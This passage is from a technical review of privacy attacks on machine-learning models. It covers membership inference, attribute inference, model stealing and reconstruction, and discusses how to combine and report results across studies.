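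The team found no clear relation between membership and attribute inference. In their attribute attack, which differs from the one Zhao and colleagues tested, the attacker uses the model's internal representation of a picture to predict something the model wasn't trained to predict, such as a person's sex from a model that classifies race. Because the test pictures weren't in the training data, the attack measures what the model can reveal about anyone's photograph, and there is little reason for it to depend on memorised training records.

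Differentially private training shows the same split. The table gives results for the smallest of the five networks without a defence and with DP-SGD at an ε between 5 and 10.

| Data | Test accuracy | Membership accuracy | Stealing agreement | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% / 83.0% | 55.9% / 50.0% | 93.2% / 92.8% | not tested |
| UTKFace | 81.8% / 69.8% | 62.6% / 50.0% | 90.7% / 84.5% | 79.2% / 78.2% |
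| CelebA | 70.6% / 65.4% | 64.5% / 50.0% | 80.3% / 90.3% | 76.4% / 73.2% |
| STL10 | 51.6% / 34.7% | 77.4% / 50.1% | 66.3% / 50.1% | not tested |

DP-SGD reduced the membership attack to guessing on every dataset, but attribute inference barely changed and the CelebA model became easier to steal. This follows from the guarantee, which limits the influence of any one record but does not limit what the model learns from patterns shared by many. An auditor who saw only the membership results would conclude that the private models were safe, although an attacker could still use them to infer people's sex or copy the models.

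### Studies since ML-Doctor

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, ran membership, attribute and property inference on the same image models, along with adversarial examples. They don't report how the attacks' success rates correlate, and they left out model stealing, so their results can't confirm the negative correlation. They tested whether one attack could strengthen another, with these results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

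- Attribute inference was 50.0% accurate alone. When the attacker first used property inference to learn how common the attribute was in the training data, and balanced their own data to match, accuracy rose to 89.4%.
- Membership inference rose from 66.4% to 85.1% when the attacker also used adversarial examples to measure how much noise it took to change the model's answer.
- In a different set-up, using property inference to adjust the membership attack's output raised its accuracy only from 63.1% to 66.9%.

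The attribute attack seemed no better than guessing on its own but became quite accurate once another attack supplied a missing fact, so testing attacks separately can understate how much a model leaks.

The closest recent comparison of membership inference with reconstruction covers published data tables instead of classifiers. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) tests 14 reconstruction attacks on the output of 13 methods for releasing personal records. Most of these methods replace the real records with artificial ones. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age and sex, and uses the released data to predict the rest.

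The researchers turned reconstruction into a membership test so they could compare the two kinds of attack. Both attacks produced almost the same ranking of release methods, but they gave conflicting results for about a third of the records. A membership test could therefore help an agency choose a release method, but it would be a poor guide to whose details an attacker could recover.

Golob and colleagues also ran the attacks on people whose records weren't in the original data. In one table of census data, a random forest that predicted a person's sex from all their other details scored 80.4% on people in the original data and 77.1% on people outside it. Guessing would score 50%. Most of the attack's success came from patterns in the population, and only the 3.3-point difference came from the person's own record.

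Reconstruction and membership inference also responded differently to the privacy budget, ε. Against a differentially private generator called MST, the random forest's reconstruction score rose from 16.0% at an ε of 0.1 to 24.1% at 10, but only to 25.4% at 1,000. Earlier work had found that membership inference against the same generator kept improving up to 1,000. The researchers' explanation is that MST can represent only limited structure in the data, which caps reconstruction early, while the release can keep revealing membership because it is a single yes-or-no fact. An agency that tested only reconstruction would see almost no change in risk when it raised ε from 10 to 1,000.

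## Can results from different studies be combined into one estimate?

Most studies of privacy attacks cover only a few datasets, so a general answer requires combining their results. Medical researchers do this with systematic reviews, which collect every study that meets fixed criteria, and with meta-analyses, which pool the studies' numbers statistically. *Distilling Information from a Flood* (Henderson and Brunskill, 2018) suggested that machine-learning researchers do the same. Reviews of privacy attacks are often less formal. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), for example, sorts 25 studies by attack path and does not attempt to follow PRISMA, the usual standard for systematic reviews.

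### Counting wins, averaging and ranking

A reader with a table of results can count how many tests each attack wins, average its scores, or rank the attacks on each dataset and average the ranks. These methods can disagree even in a small comparison. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested online LiRA on ten combinations of dataset and training recipe, once with a separate variance for each record and once with a single variance for all records. The table summarises the share of members each version identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

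| Summary of the ten tests | Separate variances | Single variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests won | 6 | 4 |
| Ordinary average | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Geometric mean | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten rates and takes the tenth root, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 10% to 20%. The single-variance version is slightly ahead on the geometric mean but behind on the other two summaries.

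Each method has a weakness. Counting wins treats all six equally, although one was 0.83% to 0.79%, a gap smaller than the usual variation between target models, and another was 15.8% to 11.3%. That larger win, on CIFAR-100, accounts for two-thirds of the difference between the ordinary averages. The geometric mean depends heavily on the traffic-sign data, where both versions did little better than guessing.

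Ranking the attacks on each dataset keeps one easy dataset from dominating the combined estimate, but it also hides how far apart the attacks are. On the traffic-sign dataset, an attack that used a single loss threshold ranked third of five with a true-positive rate of 0.100%, the same as guessing. Chen and colleagues found that rankings also change with the test protocol.

### A worked average

Suppose someone wants a single figure for how well online LiRA works on models trained with the original recipe. The LiRA team's four baselines give these results, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

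| Data | Network | Members caught | Standard deviation across 256 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10.3% | 0.56 points |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 15.8% | 0.98 points |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 0.27% | 0.06 points |
| Purchase-100 | Fully connected | 4.5% | 0.28 points |

The average is 7.7%, and no dataset is within 2.5 percentage points of it. Removing the traffic-sign dataset raises the average to 10.2%, and removing CIFAR-100 lowers it to 5.0%.

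The simplest kind of meta-analysis would be badly wrong here because it weights each result by its precision, assuming that every study measures the same true value. The traffic-sign results vary least, so they would get 94% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 0.6%.

A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true value to differ between studies. Its model is

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

where y_i is the result on dataset i, μ is the average over all datasets of the kind in question, u_i is how far dataset i's true value lies from that average, and e_i is measurement noise. The variance of u_i is the between-study variance, written τ². A simple way to estimate it is to take the variance of the four results, 45.8, and subtract the average variance due to noise, 0.3. This gives a τ of 6.7 percentage points. More than 99% of the spread therefore comes from real differences between the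 four set-ups, which include the network as well as the data. With noise this small, the four results get almost equal weight and the estimate of μ is again 7.7%.

The model also gives a prediction interval, the range in which the result on a new dataset should fall. It is wider than a confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in the average. The prediction interval is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

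where SE is the standard error of the average, here 3.4 points, and t is 3.18 for a 95% interval from four studies. The result is −16% to 32%. A negative rate is impossible, so a careful analyst would first convert each rate p to log(p / (1 − p)), the same rescaling that LiRA uses. The combined estimate then becomes 3.9%, and the prediction interval runs from 0.005% to 97%.

So results from four datasets are almost no help in predicting the result on a fifth. Within each dataset, though, the results are quite stable, with a standard deviation below one point. A developer would learn more from results for the dataset and recipe closest to their own than from any combined figure.

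### Pooling changes instead of levels

Medical meta-analyses usually pool the difference between treated and untreated patients within each trial, because much of what varies between trials then cancels out. The same approach can work here. The LiRA team's anti-overfitting recipe cut the share of members identified by a factor of 3.8 on CIFAR-10, 5.1 on CIFAR-100 and 5.4 on Purchase-100. These factors are much closer together than the baseline rates, so "about a fivefold cut" is a fair summary for those three datasets.

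Transfer learning is harder to summarise because its factors varied from 20 on CIFAR-10 to 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on the traffic signs. The team also gives an average reduction of 28-fold for transfer learning across all versions of LiRA, but a few extreme ratios strongly influence that average. In one, the share of members that offline LiRA identified on CIFAR-10 fell 190-fold, from 0.762% to 0.004%, which is a single picture out of 25,000 members.

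Regression can also estimate how the result changes with features of the data. Tobaben and colleagues, for example, used it to predict leakage from the number of classes and the number of examples per class. This is useful to developers, who want to know what to expect on data like theirs. Regression needs results from many datasets that differ in the relevant features, and four datasets are too few.

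### Two thousand experiments are not two thousand studies

Researchers have attempted at least one formal meta-analysis of membership inference attacks. They selected 115 papers for review and pooled 1,910 experiments from 42 of them. The average accuracy was 65.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64.0% to 66.0%.

That interval looks too narrow to be useful. If every experiment supplied an accuracy and counted equally, a margin of one point implies a standard deviation of about 22 points between experiments. But experiments in the same paper share code, data and often target models. If results within each paper were perfectly correlated, there would be only 42 independent results and the margin would be about seven points. Even a correct interval for the average wouldn't give the likely range of accuracy for a new attack.

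Results from different papers are also correlated, because researchers often use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Purchase-100 and Texas hospital records recur throughout the attacks that Jebreel and colleagues reviewed. If n results have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. Ten CIFAR-10 results with a correlation of 0.8 would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent results.

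Shared code has a similar effect. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) released MIMIR, a package of several attacks on language models, with *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* Using the same package makes comparisons fairer, but a bug in it would affect every study that uses it. Some studies also share authors, as the LiRA experiments and the critical review do, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

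Selective publication pushes estimates upwards. All 111 papers in the meta-analysis that gave numbers had at least one result above 50%, and half had one of 90% or more. Taking only the best result from each paper would therefore give a much higher figure than the 65% average. Weak baselines add to the problem, since researchers who invent an attack have more reason to tune it than to tune rival attacks.

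A combined estimate also depends on which targets were attacked. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) reviewed attempts to identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* reports that such a review found only six published attacks on health data. Only one of the six involved data that met a recognised standard for removing identities, and its success rate was 0.013%. An average over all six would mostly reflect badly protected data, just as an average over published membership attacks mostly reflects overfitted models.

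### Converting one metric to another

Studies that report different metrics can be compared only if they give enough numbers to convert them. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the false-positive rate equals

TPR × (1 − precision) / precision

The original shadow-model attack had a precision of 97% and a true-positive rate of 99% on CIFAR-100, so its false-positive rate was 3.06%. Jebreel and colleagues used that rate to calculate a precision of 78% at a base rate of 10%. They couldn't do this calculation for the attack on Adult, a table of personal data, because the original paper gave only the precision. An accuracy or AUC is also not enough to calculate the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

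The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the true-positive rate), is easy to misread. *PerProb* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of about 70% for attacks on text classifiers built on the language model GPT-2, and treats 50% as the score for guessing. But if half the records are members, an attacker who flags every record as a member has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, only slightly below the reported average.

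### Too few non-members

Some results are too uncertain to pool because the test had too few non-members. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how uncertain a measured rate is. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count at least as low as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the true rate at which a count at least as high would. Tobaben and colleagues use it for true-positive rates, and it works equally well for false-positive rates.

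| Non-members tested | False alarms | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.015% |
| 25,000 | 25 | 0.1% | 0.065% to 0.15% |
| 369,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.001% |

An attack with no false alarms among 1,000 non-members could still have a false-positive rate above 0.3%. For a CIFAR-10 target in the LiRA experiments, which has about 25,000 non-members, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate 15 times the intended 0.001%. These figures assume that the attacker fixed the threshold beforehand. If the experimenter instead picks a threshold that gives no false alarms on the test records, the true rate is probably higher than these figures suggest.

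### One protocol over 910 public models

Running the same attacks on many models avoids most of the problems of pooling results from different studies. *SECURITYNET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected 910 image classifiers that other people had trained and published, covering 42 datasets and 220 architectures. Of these, 245 came from research on security and privacy, and the rest were mostly trained for accuracy.

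The experiments covered only part of the database. The main tests of model stealing used 389 models trained on five datasets, and the membership results come mainly from the same five. Zhang and colleagues ran three membership attacks: flagging correctly classified records, modified entropy and a trained classifier. They gave the attacker part of the target's training data, reported only the AUC and didn't run LiRA. The study is therefore good evidence about average leakage but provides little evidence about the most exposed records.

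The results confirmed that attacks do better on overfitted models. But the correlation within a single dataset was weak (0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet), so overfitting accounted for only about 4% and 6% of the variation in attack success between models. The results also confirmed that accurate models are harder to steal, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.87 on four datasets.

Other results contradicted earlier work:

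- On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, modified entropy had an average AUC of about 0.565. The trained classifier usually did no better than guessing. Earlier papers had reported much stronger attacks on these datasets.
- On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the trained classifier did better with the three highest probabilities than with the full list, raising the AUC by an average of 5.1%. An earlier study had found no difference.
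- Attackers who used a larger network for the stolen copy did worse. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100.

The first contradiction probably arises because researchers often train poor target models. The CIFAR-100 models in well-known papers on membership inference and stealing had an average accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 78.5% for public models. Poor training can also lead researchers to underestimate leakage, since the least accurate security models leaked less than other models with the same accuracy gap. Zhang and colleagues found no published target models from any paper on membership inference or stealing, so they couldn't rerun attacks on the original models.

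### From 107 papers to four

In their position paper, Baidoo and Diboo look for patterns across studies of language models. They say they reviewed 107 publications, analysed 50 that fitted their criteria, and compared four in detail. The four are *PerProb*, the study by Duan and colleagues, the reference-model experiments of Hayes and colleagues, and *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024). Baidoo and Diboo's descriptions of three of them don't match the originals.

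| Study | Baidoo and Diboo's description | What the study did |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | BERT-style model; data split after training; accuracy and AUC | GPT-2 and GPT-Neo; the classifier's own training and test sets; precision, recall and F1 |
| Puerto and colleagues | BERT and GPT models; split partly after training; AUC of about 0.7 | Pythia and GPT-Neo; the Pile's existing training and held-out parts; AUC from 0.50 to 0.94 |
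| Hayes and colleagues | Split after training; no true-positive or false-positive rates | Random half of a fixed pool, drawn before training; AUC and true-positive rates at fixed false-positive rates |

The model types matter because BERT fills gaps in a text, while GPT models predict the next word. Baidoo and Diboo warn against comparing results across the two.

The errors about data splits undermine one of the paper's main findings. Baidoo and Diboo cite these three studies as evidence that researchers inflate their results by choosing members and non-members after training. But Hayes and colleagues assigned membership at random, and Puerto and colleagues used the same source of members and non-members as Duan and colleagues, whose split Baidoo and Diboo describe as controlled. Choosing the groups after training is a real problem, as the blind baselines showed on other test sets, but these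 studies aren't evidence of it.

Baidoo and Diboo's count of 107 publications is also hard to check, because their bibliography has only about 60 entries. One of those entries, *Are We Learning Yet?* by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reviews exactly 107 survey papers from fields such as computer vision and recommender systems. The matching number may be a coincidence, but a reader can't tell which 107 publications Baidoo and Diboo mean.

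Even if the four results were described correctly, they couldn't be pooled, because the studies address different questions. Puerto and colleagues tested whether attacks improve with more text. They cut each text into pieces, calculated ten weak membership signals for each piece, combined them with a formula fitted to known members and non-members, and compared the scores with those of other known non-members. On research papers, with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC rose from 0.501 for a sentence to 0.528 for a paragraph, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers, so an average of these numbers would be meaningless.

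The 0.943 also calls for caution because the researchers drew their 1,000 collections of non-members from only about 4,800 papers, enough for nine collections that don't overlap. Combining hundreds of texts would also magnify any small difference between members and non-members that has nothing to do with training.

Baidoo and Diboo propose a single score, HALOB-MIA, that combines five signals of leakage. It wouldn't work as defined, because it scores every record between 0 and 1 and averages the scores over members and non-members together. On a balanced test, an attack that gave all members 1 and all non-members 0 would average 0.5, the same as an attack that gave every record 0.5. Their example weights also add up to 1.1 instead of 1. Their advice to report several metrics, including true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, is sound and doesn't depend on the score.

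### What a study must report

Later researchers could combine results much more easily if every study reported the following:

- the numbers of members and non-members tested, and how many of each the attack flagged at each threshold (ideally with a score for every record, so that others can calculate any metric);
- how the experimenters chose the members, the non-members and the threshold, and how well a blind baseline did;
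- the target's accuracy and average loss on training and test data, its training recipe and, where privacy allows, the model itself;
- the number of shadow models, the tuning given to each attack and the source of its code;
- results for every dataset tried, including failures;
- the variation between retrained targets, and which results share data or models.
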